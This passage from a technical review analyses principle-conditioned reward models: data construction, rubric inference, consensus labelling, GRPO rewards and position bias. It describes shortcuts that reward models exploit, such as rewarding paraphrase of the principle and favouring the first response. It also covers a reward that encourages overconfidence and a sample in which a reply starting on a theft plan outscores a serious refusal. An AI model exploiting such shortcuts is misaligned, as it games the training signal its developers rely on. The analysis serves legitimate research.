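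Lee and colleagues trained their reward model, Janus-RM, on about 66,000 of these pairs. When they used it for reinforcement learning, it rewarded responses for paraphrasing the system message. The training data encourages this shortcut because the preferred response was written for the given message and often shares its vocabulary, while the rejected response was written for a different message. Further training on ordinary comparisons, mostly from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, prevented the problem. RPR could encourage the same shortcut, since its preferred responses also tend to repeat words from the criterion.

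The researchers tested Janus-RM by having it pick one of 64 responses that a policy wrote to each prompt. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's average grade for the policy's answers on Multifaceted Bench from 4.14 to 4.28 out of 5, and from 4.24 to 4.31 for a policy that had already had preference training. These gains are small, and they could come from picking generally better answers, since there was no comparison with a reward model that doesn't see the principle.

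### Reversing a user's past choices

Some reward models must infer the principle from examples. A personalised reward model might use several of a user's past choices between responses to predict which of two new responses the user would prefer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models' predictions depend on which responses the user chose. They gave the model four past comparisons and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of them, without changing the responses themselves. They kept only swaps that implied the opposite preference on the new pair under the rules used to simulate the users.

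The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that change after the swap. It should be 100%, but it averaged 14.05% across three datasets and two small models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters). Telling the 0.5-billion-parameter model to pay explicit attention to the labels raised the flip rate from 6.83% to 8.98% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.82% to 8.17% on another.

The first of those datasets has two simulated users, one who prefers the more helpful response and one who prefers the more honest response. An ordinary reward model that saw no past choices scored 49.88% on it, almost exactly the 50% predicted for balanced reversals, so ignoring the context gained the model nothing in training. With past choices in the input, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 97.06% on the training data but only 53.33% on new prompts. It had learned to use the context in a way that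 didn't generalise, such as recognising which earlier questions appeared with which answer. Reversals therefore don't guarantee that a model will learn to use the context correctly, even though a model that ignores it will fail.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to let the past choices change some of the model's weights temporarily. Each comparison adds a small update that raises the scores of responses similar to the chosen one and lowers the scores of responses similar to the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the update. If m₀ is the model's margin between two new responses before any updates and d is the change the updates make, then

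margin with the original labels = m₀ + d

margin with all labels swapped = m₀ − d

The verdict flips only if d is larger in magnitude than m₀. With m₀ = 0.5 and d = 1, the margin goes from 1.5 to −0.5, so the verdict flips. With d = 0.3, it goes from 0.8 to 0.2, so the verdict stays the same. The researchers proved the equal and opposite change for a simplified one-layer model. In their experiments, the flip rate rose to 77.81%, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the dataset with two users rose from 53.33% to 75.40%.

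Larger models given more examples may not need their weights changed. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to read up to 16 comparisons as context, then tested them with up to 64. When the comparisons favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the models followed this reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. However, they needed many comparisons to match an ordinary reward model on RM-Bench. Their accuracy was 60.5% with one comparison and 70.8% with 64, while the ordinary model scored 70.2% with none.

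A reward model given a written principle doesn't have to infer the standard, so a flip rate of 14% on past choices doesn't imply the same failure with written principles. Past choices can also be converted into a written principle. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test pairs from the point of view of five invented users, each with a written profile, and then write a new profile for each user from a sample of their choices. Their fine-tuned reward model agreed with the users' labels 52.8% of the time with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the original profile.

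## Extracting principles from human feedback

GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the principles in RPR and the Multifaceted Collection, along with the responses. Principles can also come from the many judgments people have already made of chatbot answers. Some of these judgments include written reasons, which need sorting and checking. Most record only which of two responses a person chose, so a language model has to guess the reason.

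### From a written comment to a yes-or-no label

NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues found no data that paired a response with a principle and a verdict, so they converted the HelpSteer3-Feedback dataset into that form. It has 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses, and up to three written comments on each response. More than 7,000 people wrote the comments, which are about 50 to 250 words long.

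DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, reads one comment at a time and lists the principles behind it. For each principle, it must quote a supporting passage from the comment and then say whether the response being commented on satisfies the principle (yes, no or partially). The prompt template doesn't include that response, so the model can't easily add its own opinion of it. The template also gives no worked examples, because in early trials they heavily skewed the principles the model listed.

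This produced about 1.2 million principles, or roughly five per comment. Three filters then removed about a fifth of them:

- Without having to quote, the model frequently invented principles. A string-matching program scores how well each quotation matches the comment, from 0 to 100, and the researchers dropped principles that scored 60 or less (2.2%).
- They dropped "helpfulness" (4.5%), because every comment opens with an overall grade for helpfulness.
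- They dropped principles marked "partially" (13.8%).

The consensus filter removed most of the rest. Annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "correctness" and "accuracy of information", so an embedding model turns each principle into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two principles with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

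similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A principle is kept only if every other annotator of the same response named a principle whose similarity to it is above 0.8. This leaves about 100,000 principles, or 33,000 when matching principles from three annotators count as one.

In an example from the paper, an annotator calls a coding answer mostly helpful because it fixes the problem, gives the full corrected code and follows the user's requirements. The annotator adds that line 5, where "<" replaces "<=", should have had a code comment. The table shows how the filters process this feedback. The first five quotations are real, but the last one, most of the principle names and all the similarities are made up.

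| Principle | Quotation | Verdict | Best match with each other annotator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "mostly helpful" | Partially | – | Dropped: overall grade |
| Problem resolution | "resolves the issue directly" | Yes | 0.84, 0.62 | Dropped: only one match |
| Completeness of code | "provides the corrected full code" | Yes | 0.77, 0.71 | Dropped: no match |
| Adherence to requirements | "follows the user's requirements" | Yes | 0.91, 0.86 | Kept |
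| Inline comments | "could be better if the code contained inline comments" | No | 0.58, 0.49 | Dropped: no match |
| Speed | "runs quickly" | Yes | – | Dropped: not in the feedback |

This produces one training example, which consists of the conversation with its response, the principle "adherence to requirements", and the answer "Yes". The example leaves out the annotator's only criticism, which was also the most specific remark.

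The principles in the real data also tend to be general. The most common words in the 1,414 distinct principles are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". Comments with any principles left seem to have 1.27 on average, which implies that about two-thirds of the comments have none left. Wang and colleagues accepted this loss because they had plenty of principles and wanted to avoid training on one person's taste.

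The consensus rule compares the names of principles, but the paper describes no similar check on the annotators' verdicts. If two annotators find a response clear and a third finds it unclear, "clarity" still passes.

### Checking the labels

Three volunteers checked 126 random examples to see whether the principle and its verdict were faithful to the feedback. By majority vote, they judged 88.9% of the examples faithful. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.447. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, because raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. If each volunteer approved 85% of the examples, chance agreement would be 74.5%, and a kappa of 0.447 would mean actual agreement of about 86%.

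Still, about one label in nine misrepresents the feedback, if the sample is typical. The volunteers also didn't check whether the annotator was right about the response.

Nearly two-thirds of the remaining verdicts are "yes", so a reward model could learn to favour "yes" for some principles regardless of the response. That does little harm in GRPO if the bias is the same for every response. When Wang and colleagues balanced the verdicts for each principle, which left about 16,000 examples, the RM-Bench score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 and the JudgeBench score stayed at 76.3. The imbalance evidently wasn't a serious problem, though the smaller dataset may have hidden some benefit of balancing.

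### How much agreement to require

Wang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 after inspecting examples, then retrained the scalar model with a looser and a stricter one.

| Minimum similarity | Training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the default threshold of 0.8 leads the looser one by 14 pairs and the stricter one by nine, which is weak evidence that it is the best setting. More strikingly, the stricter threshold keeps about a ninth as much data as the looser one, yet does nearly as well on RM-Bench and slightly better on JudgeBench.

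### What a variety of principles adds

For another comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single principle, helpfulness. They labelled a response "yes" if all three annotators had called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if all three had called it slightly helpful or unhelpful. They also tested the model trained on many principles, giving it "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question.

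| Principles in training | Principle in testing | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | One chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Many | Accuracy of information | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |

Training on many principles raises the RM-Bench score by 2.0 points, even when the developer then uses only one. All of that gain comes from the chat category, where accuracy rises from 74.2 to 84.6, while mathematics, code and safety each get slightly worse. The gain is also concentrated in the hard pairs, where the worse response has the more impressive style. Accuracy rises from 72.2 to 79.6 on these pairs but stays at 85.3 on the easy ones. This may be because a model trained on clarity, accuracy and completeness as separate questions learns to distinguish accuracy from good presentation. The test question may also matter, since a model asked about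 "accuracy of information" should reward style less than one asked about "helpfulness".

Training on many principles improves results on JudgeBench only if the developer also chooses a principle for each category. That choice can give the model a good deal of information about which response is correct. For safety prompts in RM-Bench, for example, the researchers used "safety compliance" when the right response was a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it was an answer. About two-thirds of the gain on RM-Bench from choosing principles by category comes from these safety prompts. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the researchers used "ethical compliance", which seems a poor fit for logic problems.

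Model size also affects how much training on many principles helps. With 70 billion parameters, the model trained on many principles beat a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench, but with 8 billion it led by only 1.1 points on each.

The data gives the model a weaker incentive to use the principle than preference reversals would. The clearest incentive comes from responses that satisfy one principle and violate another. Comments average 1.27 principles, so at most about a quarter of the responses can have two or more, and many of those will satisfy all of their principles or violate all of them.

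### Rubrics from bare choices

For choices without comments, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as finding a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. The method prompts a language model for candidate principles, groups similar ones, picks one from each group and tests how well it predicts the choices. Some candidates are far too specific. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a principle that favours responses engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

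*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) infers a separate rubric for each prompt. GPT-4.1 mini reads the prompt and two responses, marked as chosen and rejected. It first lists the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a length limit, as "hard rules". Then it looks for reasons the chosen response is better and rewrites each as a general "principle", leaving out names, numbers and facts specific to the topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then compares the two responses using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if Gemini picks the rejected response. When a prompt has a ranked list of responses, the rubric must reproduce at least half of the pairwise comparisons.

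In one example from Liu, Xu and colleagues, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The chosen response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both follow the hard rule of writing the sentence in the negative, but only the chosen one follows the principle of keeping the original sentence's structure.

The finished dataset covers about 35,700 prompts, but many of the preferences came from models rather than people. For the science and medical prompts, several language models wrote the responses and two existing reward models ranked them. In those cases, the rubric is a guess at why two reward models that weren't given a principle scored one response higher.

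Liu, Xu and colleagues used this data to train Rubric-RM, a pair of 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses it to choose between two responses. Because the rubric doesn't depend on the responses, a developer can store it and reuse it for every response to that prompt. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on ten sets of test pairs. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 57.7% when prompted to write a rubric and judge with it.

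More than half of that gain comes from the two parts of RewardBench 2 that test whether responses follow precise instructions and stay on topic. Hard rules should help most on tests like these. Because these rules come from the prompt, a model can learn to write them without inferring why anyone preferred a response. On ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, the gain was only 1.8 points.

### Evidence first, then rules

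Most rubrics in OpenRubrics have at least seven items. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, suspected that many of these items were redundant. They deleted up to three random items from each rubric and retrained the judge, whose accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. They took this as proof of redundancy. Accuracy may also have held up because the judge learned to pick the better response without relying much on the rubric, which they could have tested by deleting every item.

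Their own method starts with a profile of each response. A large model, Qwen3-235B, picks the relevant dimensions from a list that includes factual accuracy, format and conciseness. For each dimension, it records a pass, a fail or a partial pass, along with a quotation from the response and the related requirement from the prompt. It then uses the two profiles to write the fewest rules needed to tell the responses apart. A filter again keeps only the rubrics that lead to the labelled choice.

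The researchers used 3,000 pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write such rubrics, and gave the rubrics to an untrained Qwen3-8B judge. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the one-step version, Qwen3-235B wrote the training rubrics without making profiles first.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| One-step rubric | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
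| Rubric based on profiles | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 |

With 1,000 pairs the average was already 85.6, and with 12,000 it was only 86.0.

These are large gains, but CDRRM's rubric writer sees both responses even at test time, unlike Rubric-RM's, so it can decide which response is better and write rules to match. For a geometry problem, one of its rules is that the answer must be 1 + √2, so the rubric writer had already solved the problem. The training procedure may encourage this. The instructions for writing the training rubrics tell the model not to assume that a label shows the better answer, but the output format has a field for the expected winner that is already filled in with "A".

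Rules of this kind are also poorly suited to reinforcement learning. If each pair of responses gets its own rubric, eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs, which may be judged by up to 28 different standards.

### Reason or rationalisation

A single choice can have many possible reasons. Suppose someone prefers a short, accurate explanation of why the sky is blue to a long one that contains an error. "Be brief" and "be accurate" both reproduce the choice, so both pass a label-consistency filter. The two principles favor different answers only when the accurate answer is the longer one. *RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones on pairs chosen partly because they contain such conflicts.

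One of CDRRM's examples may be a rationalisation of this kind. The prompt asks for a summary of a marketing company's website, and the rejected response is long and breaks off mid-sentence. The generated rubric requires a complete answer without extra headings, which leads to the right choice. But the example comes from RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, and only the rejected response lists software development among the company's services. If that is the error behind the label, the rubric selects the right response but misses the reason it was preferred.

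A consistency filter catches rubrics that clearly point to the wrong response. It is much worse at catching rubrics that have no effect, because the judge can often find the preferred response without help. When Liu, Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on human preferences from HelpSteer3, it picked the preferred response 70.3% of the time without a rubric and 71.4% with one. A rubric that the judge ignored would therefore pass about 70% of the time on similar pairs. If half of all rubrics had no effect and the other half always passed, 41% of the rubrics that passed would have no effect.

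A stricter filter would first run the judge without the rubric, then keep only the rubrics that change a wrong choice to a right one. This would discard many good rubrics for easy pairs. A rubric could also pass even if its reason for preferring the response differed from the annotator's. The filter would also discard correct rubrics that the judge applies badly, as R3's agreement filter probably does.

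Inferred principles also depend on the model that infers them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that votes based on lists of principles from different language models agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for lists from the same model. Even with a fixed list, the verdict depends on how the list is applied. A language model reading the whole list agreed with a majority vote over its principles on only 73% of pairs.

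Sometimes an annotator may have no reason for a rating that a model could extract. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. A model asked why the greeting rated 100 was better than the one rated 10 could still produce a plausible principle.

Testing a principle on many response pairs gives better evidence than testing it on the pair that suggested it. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, point out that the responses in many pairs differ in length, but the longer one is preferred only about half the time. They kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, and this raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. A criterion can still pass this test because it tends to occur with the real reason for the preference, as detail may occur with accuracy.

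Written comments avoid much of this guesswork, though people can rationalise too. An annotator may praise a response's clarity when they actually preferred it for its friendly tone. This does little harm for Wang and colleagues' purposes, because the label records only whether the response is clear, which can be true whatever the annotator's reason for preferring it.

The same holds for a judge trained on inferred rubrics. If the preferred response satisfies the rubric better, the example teaches the judge to apply that rubric correctly, even if the annotator chose the response for a different reason. A wrongly inferred reason affects the model that writes rubrics more, because that model learns to include the reason in rubrics for new prompts. Developers can avoid this problem by writing the principles themselves and using only the judge.

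## Reward models trained to reason from the principle before scoring

When a developer supplies the principle, the reward model still has to work out how it applies to each response. SALMON's reward model and NVIDIA's scalar model do this in a single step. Yu and colleagues' RewardAnything writes out its reasoning first, as does a generative model that NVIDIA trained alongside its scalar one. Prometheus and R3 also write before they score, but they learned by imitating text from a stronger model. RewardAnything and NVIDIA's generative model learned by reinforcement learning, which reinforces their own written reasoning when it leads to a correct verdict.

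### What RewardAnything reads and writes

RewardAnything takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses. It writes out its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5, and then ranks the whole list to break ties. A 5 requires perfect adherence to the principle and excellent quality, and a response that contradicts the principle gets a 1. The model's standing instructions are to prioritize the principle over its usual preferences, but not to endorse harmful content.

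In a sample output from the paper, a user asks how to steal a PlayStation, and the principle is to tease gently. The model gives 5 to a playful reply that hints at a plan before advising against theft, and 4 to a joking refusal that suggests legal alternatives. A reply that starts listing tools and steps gets 2, and a serious refusal gets 1. The model then ranks the serious refusal third and the list of steps last, contradicting its scores. Training a policy on the scores would teach it to prefer starting to help with the theft over refusing seriously, while training on the ranking would teach it to prefer the serious refusal.

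### Labels from four language models

Yu and colleagues compiled 200 principles by hand, covering content, logic, structure, style and tone, and used 150 of them for training. They took prompts from a public preference dataset and had language models write responses meant to follow a given principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each list of responses. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. That is about 43 pairs per example, close to the 45 in a list of ten responses.

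Because the models wrote each list of responses for one principle, the method doesn't produce preference reversals. A reward model could get many of these labels right by recognising good writing.

The four judges often disagree, so Yu and colleagues merge their verdicts with a consensus algorithm:

1. Take one judge's ranking, from best to worst.
2. Find the longest chain of responses, in that order, in which at least three of the four judges score each response at least as high as the next one. The chain may skip responses.
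3. Do the same with the other judges' rankings and keep the longest chain overall.
4. Add the skipped responses at the end, and copy the scores of the judge whose ranking supplied the chain.

The second step doesn't require trying every possible chain. If L(i) is the length of the longest chain that ends at the response in place i, then

L(i) = 1 + the largest L(j) among earlier places j with enough votes over i

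and L(i) = 1 if no earlier response has enough votes. The algorithm works down the ranking once, filling in these lengths as it goes.

The following scores are invented.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All four judges put A above B. They split two against two over C, so C can't be in a chain with A or B, and the longest chain is A, B. The algorithm then adds C at the end, although two judges gave it the highest score. If the chain came from Judge 1's ranking, the label also uses Judge 1's scores, which are 4 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C, so C is ranked last despite having the highest score.

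A second problem is that the paper's text requires three votes for every pair in the chain, but its pseudocode checks only neighbouring pairs. Suppose four judges rank four responses ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three judges put A above B, three put B above C, and three put C above D, so the ranking ABCD passes even though three judges put D above A. The other three rankings also pass, and the algorithm keeps whichever it tries first.

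Judges that mostly agree will rarely produce cases this extreme. But Yu and colleagues used human checks only on the benchmark they built by the same method, so any such labels stayed in the training data.

### How the training rewards a verdict

Yu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and trained it with GRPO. The reward model takes the place usually held by the policy. It writes 20 evaluations of the same list, and GRPO reinforces the ones that match the consensus label better than the group's average. The reward for an evaluation is

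reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part checks that the output includes substantial reasoning, can be parsed by a program, contains both scores and a ranking, scores most or all of the responses, and has scores that agree with the ranking. When a label contradicts itself, as in the example with C, any evaluation that fully matches it must contradict itself too.

The accuracy part combines four measures:

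- A penalty for each pair in the wrong order, which grows with the difference between their true scores.
- A comparison of the overall pattern of scores, such as their mean and variance.
- Partial credit for scores close to the true ones.
- Agreement between the rankings, using Kendall's tau and a check on whether the top responses match.

The paper gives neither an exact formula for the penalty nor the weights of the four measures, so the table uses a simple version in which the penalty for a reversed pair is the difference between its true scores. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1. The differences for the three pairs add up to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. One evaluation swaps the scores of A and B, and another swaps those of B and C.

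| | A and B swapped | B and C swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Scores given to A, B and C | 2, 5, 1 | 5, 1, 2 |
| Penalty for reversed pairs | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Total distance from the true scores | 6 | 2 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean and variance | Correct | Correct |
| Best response | Wrong | Correct |

Kendall's tau only counts reversed pairs, so it treats the two mistakes alike. The first mistake is much worse for training a policy, because it gives a higher reward to a response that deserves a 2 than to one that deserves a 5. The weighted penalty is three times as large for that mistake. Reordering the scores doesn't change their mean or variance, so these mainly discourage the model from giving every response a 3.

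### Removing one part at a time

Yu and colleagues tested several versions of the model on RABench, their benchmark of unfamiliar principles. The table shows how often each version ranked a pair of responses correctly.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 81.9 |
| No format reward | 78.5 |
| Accuracy reward only for exact matches | 78.2 |
| No reasoning at test time | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
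| Qwen3-8B without this training | 71.3 |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3 |

The full RewardAnything model scores 14.5 points higher than the principle-blind control, the version without principles, which is good evidence that it uses the principle's text. But the control still scores 67.4%, well above the 50% that a principle-blind model would score on preference reversals, so the better response in many of these pairs is recognisable without the principle.

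Training on pairs gains only 1.9 points over the base model. Yu and colleagues see this as evidence for training on lists, which they say lets the model learn finer distinctions. The paper doesn't state whether the pair-trained model was also tested on pairs. If it had to rank long lists after training only on pairs, the unfamiliar format accounts for part of its smaller gain.

Without its reasoning, the model scores 14.3 points lower in mathematics and about 7 points lower in chat, code and safety. The drop is largest in mathematics probably because the judge has to check a solution step by step. The test only shows that a model trained to reason depends on its reasoning. A model trained from the start to score in one step might do better than 73.9%, and LMUnit, which was trained to take its scores from probabilities, did worse when it wrote an explanation first.

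### Does the supervised result show memorisation?

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce target texts, has the lowest figure in the table. Yu and colleagues suggest that it tends to make the model overfit and memorise, while GRPO helps the model generalise.

An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on the training data, so overfitting can't be confirmed. The supervised model is 5.1 points worse than the model that never saw a principle, and 9.0 points worse than Qwen3-8B before any of this training. The training must have damaged judgement that the base model already had, because failing to learn the new principles wouldn't explain these gaps.

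Missing reasoning could be the cause. The consensus algorithm produces scores and a ranking but no explanation. If the target texts contained only those, the supervised model learned to answer without reasoning, and removing the reasoning lowers even the full model's score by 8.0 points. The paper doesn't report what the target texts contained or how long the supervised training ran. For GRPO it lists ten passes through 4,000 examples, which could be far too many for supervised training.

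Yu and colleagues' explanation has some outside support. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, says that supervised fine-tuning often harms performance outside the target domain, although it is discussing agents that use tools. In R3, however, supervised training on written reasoning improved the same family of Qwen3 models, so supervised training doesn't have to ruin a judge, at least when the targets include reasoning.

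Yu and colleagues describe their supervised version as resembling SALMON's approach, but this resemblance is also loose. SALMON's reward model learned to assign a numerical score from comparisons and was never trained to reproduce a text.

The 62.3% result shows only that this supervised run failed. A fairer test of the general claim would be to fine-tune the model on those of its own evaluations that matched the labels, including the reasoning, and then compare its accuracy on familiar and new principles.

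### NVIDIA's generative model

Wang and colleagues' generative reward model judges one response against one principle. They trained it from Qwen3-32B on the same yes-or-no labels as the scalar model. The template includes instructions to think step by step, cite concrete evidence from the conversation, and end with a final judgement of "Yes" or "No". The score is a log-odds, calculated as for the scalar model but with the probabilities taken after the reasoning. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025) includes code that lets the model write up to 16,000 tokens and then reads the two probabilities.

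Wang and colleagues also used the log-odds as the reward when training the judge with GRPO, presumably with the sign reversed when the correct answer is "No". A confident correct verdict therefore earns more than a hesitant one, and a confident mistake is penalized equally heavily. The reward is 4.60 when the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, 0.41 when it gives the correct answer 0.6, and −4.60 when it gives the wrong answer 0.99.

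This reward has a side effect: it favours overconfidence. Suppose the evidence in a group of similar cases supports "Yes", but the label is "Yes" only 60% of the time. If the model's log-odds are r, its average reward is

0.6 × r − 0.4 × r = 0.2 × r

The average keeps growing with r. It is 0.08 at the calibrated probability of 0.6 and 0.92 at a probability of 0.99. The ordinary supervised loss, −log of the probability given to the correct label, is lowest on average at 0.6.

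The software that runs the model returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If "Yes" or "No" is not among them, Wang and colleagues set the reward to −50. They expect this to improve calibration by discouraging very low probabilities. The penalty stops the model from pushing one answer out of the top 20, but the model can still be very overconfident while both answers remain there.

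Overconfidence pushes more probabilities close to 0 or 1, where log-odds exaggerate small differences. Once the reasoning concludes "Yes", the probability may be close to 1 for every acceptable response. The reasoning also varies from one run to the next. If one run ends with a probability of 0.999 for "Yes" and another with 0.001, the same response scores 6.9 in the first run and −6.9 in the second. The scalar model generates no reasoning, so its scores don't vary in this way.

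### The effect of order

RewardAnything's accuracy on JudgeBench was 77.1% when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. Accuracy was 62.6% when Wang and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders.

JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so these percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts.

| RewardAnything's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 219 |
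| Right only when the better response came first | 51 |
| Right only when the better response came second | 9 |
| Wrong in both orders | 71 |

The verdict depended on the order in 60 pairs, or 17%. In 51 of those, the model chose whichever response came first.

The rule that both orders must agree also makes a judge that compares pairs look worse beside one that scores single responses, which has only one chance to be wrong. The rule accounts for 8.5 of the 18.8 points by which NVIDIA's generative model beats RewardAnything on JudgeBench. Whether that is unfair depends on how the judge is used. A developer who shows RewardAnything each pair once, in a random order, should expect it to be right 71.1% of the time.

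The order of the responses still affects better models. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test in which judges choose between two formal mathematical proofs, found that Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in proofs, scored 94.9% and 9.8%, so it chose the first proof almost regardless of its content. GPT-4o was biased towards the second proof. Because the bias differs between models, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from the first response's score.

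The JudgeBench test used lists of two responses, while RewardAnything's training lists had close to ten, so its position bias could be larger or smaller in longer lists. According to the project page by Yu and colleagues, their software hides the responses' names and shuffles the list before the model sees it. Shuffling prevents one source of responses from always benefiting, but the response randomly placed first may still get an undeserved advantage.

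Judging one response at a time removes bias from the order of responses, but the order of the score options can still affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that language models tend to prefer score options at particular positions in a rubric's list. Averaging over a few random orders of the options reduced the resulting error for most models. NVIDIA's template always mentions "Yes" before "No", which could bias the model towards one of them. GRPO cancels this bias if it is equal for every response.

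### Cost against bias

A reward model can score responses one at a time (pointwise), two at a time (pairwise), or all at once (listwise). For n responses, pointwise scoring takes n calls to the model, comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, and listwise scoring takes one.

The table's example has 16 responses of 500 tokens each, and the prompt and principle together take 200 tokens. The judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, except in the single listwise call, for which the table uses RewardAnything's output limit of 2,048 tokens.

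| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 16 | 11,200 | 16,000 |
| Pairwise, every pair | 120 | 144,000 | 120,000 |
| Pairwise, in a circle | 16 | 19,200 | 16,000 |
| Listwise | 1 | 8,200 | 2,048 |

A model usually takes much longer to write text than to read it, because it produces tokens one after another. Listwise scoring is therefore by far the fastest way to use a judge that reasons. Comparing every pair in both orders to cancel position bias would double the 120 calls to 240.

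NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses fewer comparisons than judging every pair. The judge compares each response only with the next one, and the last with the first. Each response is therefore compared twice, once in each position, and its reward is the average of its two scores. This averaging reduces position bias, as in SALMON's labelling. However, because each response is compared with only two of the 15 others, an unusually strong or weak neighbour can distort its reward.

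Nano's judge does not take a principle as input. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a successor that follows principles, which NVIDIA uses to guide its model's behaviour on subjects such as identity and safety. A later judge from NVIDIA (2026) also accepts principles and compares two responses at a time, so the company has not settled on the single-response format that Wang and colleagues recommend.

Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, as SALMON's labelling rule can, and counting wins then gives all three responses in the cycle the same reward. To resolve such cycles, *RRC* (2026) asks the judge about each pair several times and uses the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most votes. Suppose that in five votes on each pair, A beats B by 5–0, B beats C by 4–1, and C beats A by 3–2. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of the 15 votes, more than any other ranking,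 so the rule chooses it despite the 3–2 vote for C over A. The Kemeny rule counts every pair in the ranking, unlike the pseudocode for RewardAnything's labels. But five votes on every pair of 16 responses would take 600 calls to the judge.

Listwise scoring avoids contradictory rankings because the judge writes only one, but its position bias is harder to remove. Running the list forwards and then backwards would cancel a bias that changes steadily from top to bottom, but not one that favours both ends over the middle. Placing each of 16 responses in every position would take 16 calls. The judge would read the whole list each time, for a total of 131,200 tokens, nearly as many as it would read to compare every pair.

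Lists also have to fit within the model's input and output limits. RewardAnything's training settings allow an input of 2,048 tokens, so ten responses can have at most about 200 tokens each, or roughly 150 words, and the prompt and principle reduce that further. The output limit leaves room for about the same amount of reasoning per response. A judge trained this way has had little training in comparing ten long answers to a difficult question.

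The example training code on the project page sends RewardAnything one response at a time and uses the resulting score as the reward. This takes as many calls as pointwise scoring and avoids position bias between responses, but it loses the advantage of lists, because the model can no longer compare responses. The reward is a whole number from 1 to 5, so ties within a GRPO group are much more likely than with NVIDIA's log-odds.

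## Training an assistant with rewards conditioned on principles

To train an assistant, a developer puts the reward model inside a loop. Each pass has five steps:

1. The training software draws a prompt x from a stock of prompts.
2. The policy writes one or more responses. It sees only the prompt.
3. The software chooses one or more principles for the prompt.
4. The reward model reads the prompt, the principles and a response, and returns a score.
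5. PPO or GRPO updates the policy.

Because the policy never sees the principle, it can't treat it as an instruction, and whatever the principle rewards becomes a habit.

If the principle for a prompt varies from one pass to the next, the policy can't adapt to each one. It does best by maximising the average score:

average score = Σ P(p | x) · r(x, y, p)

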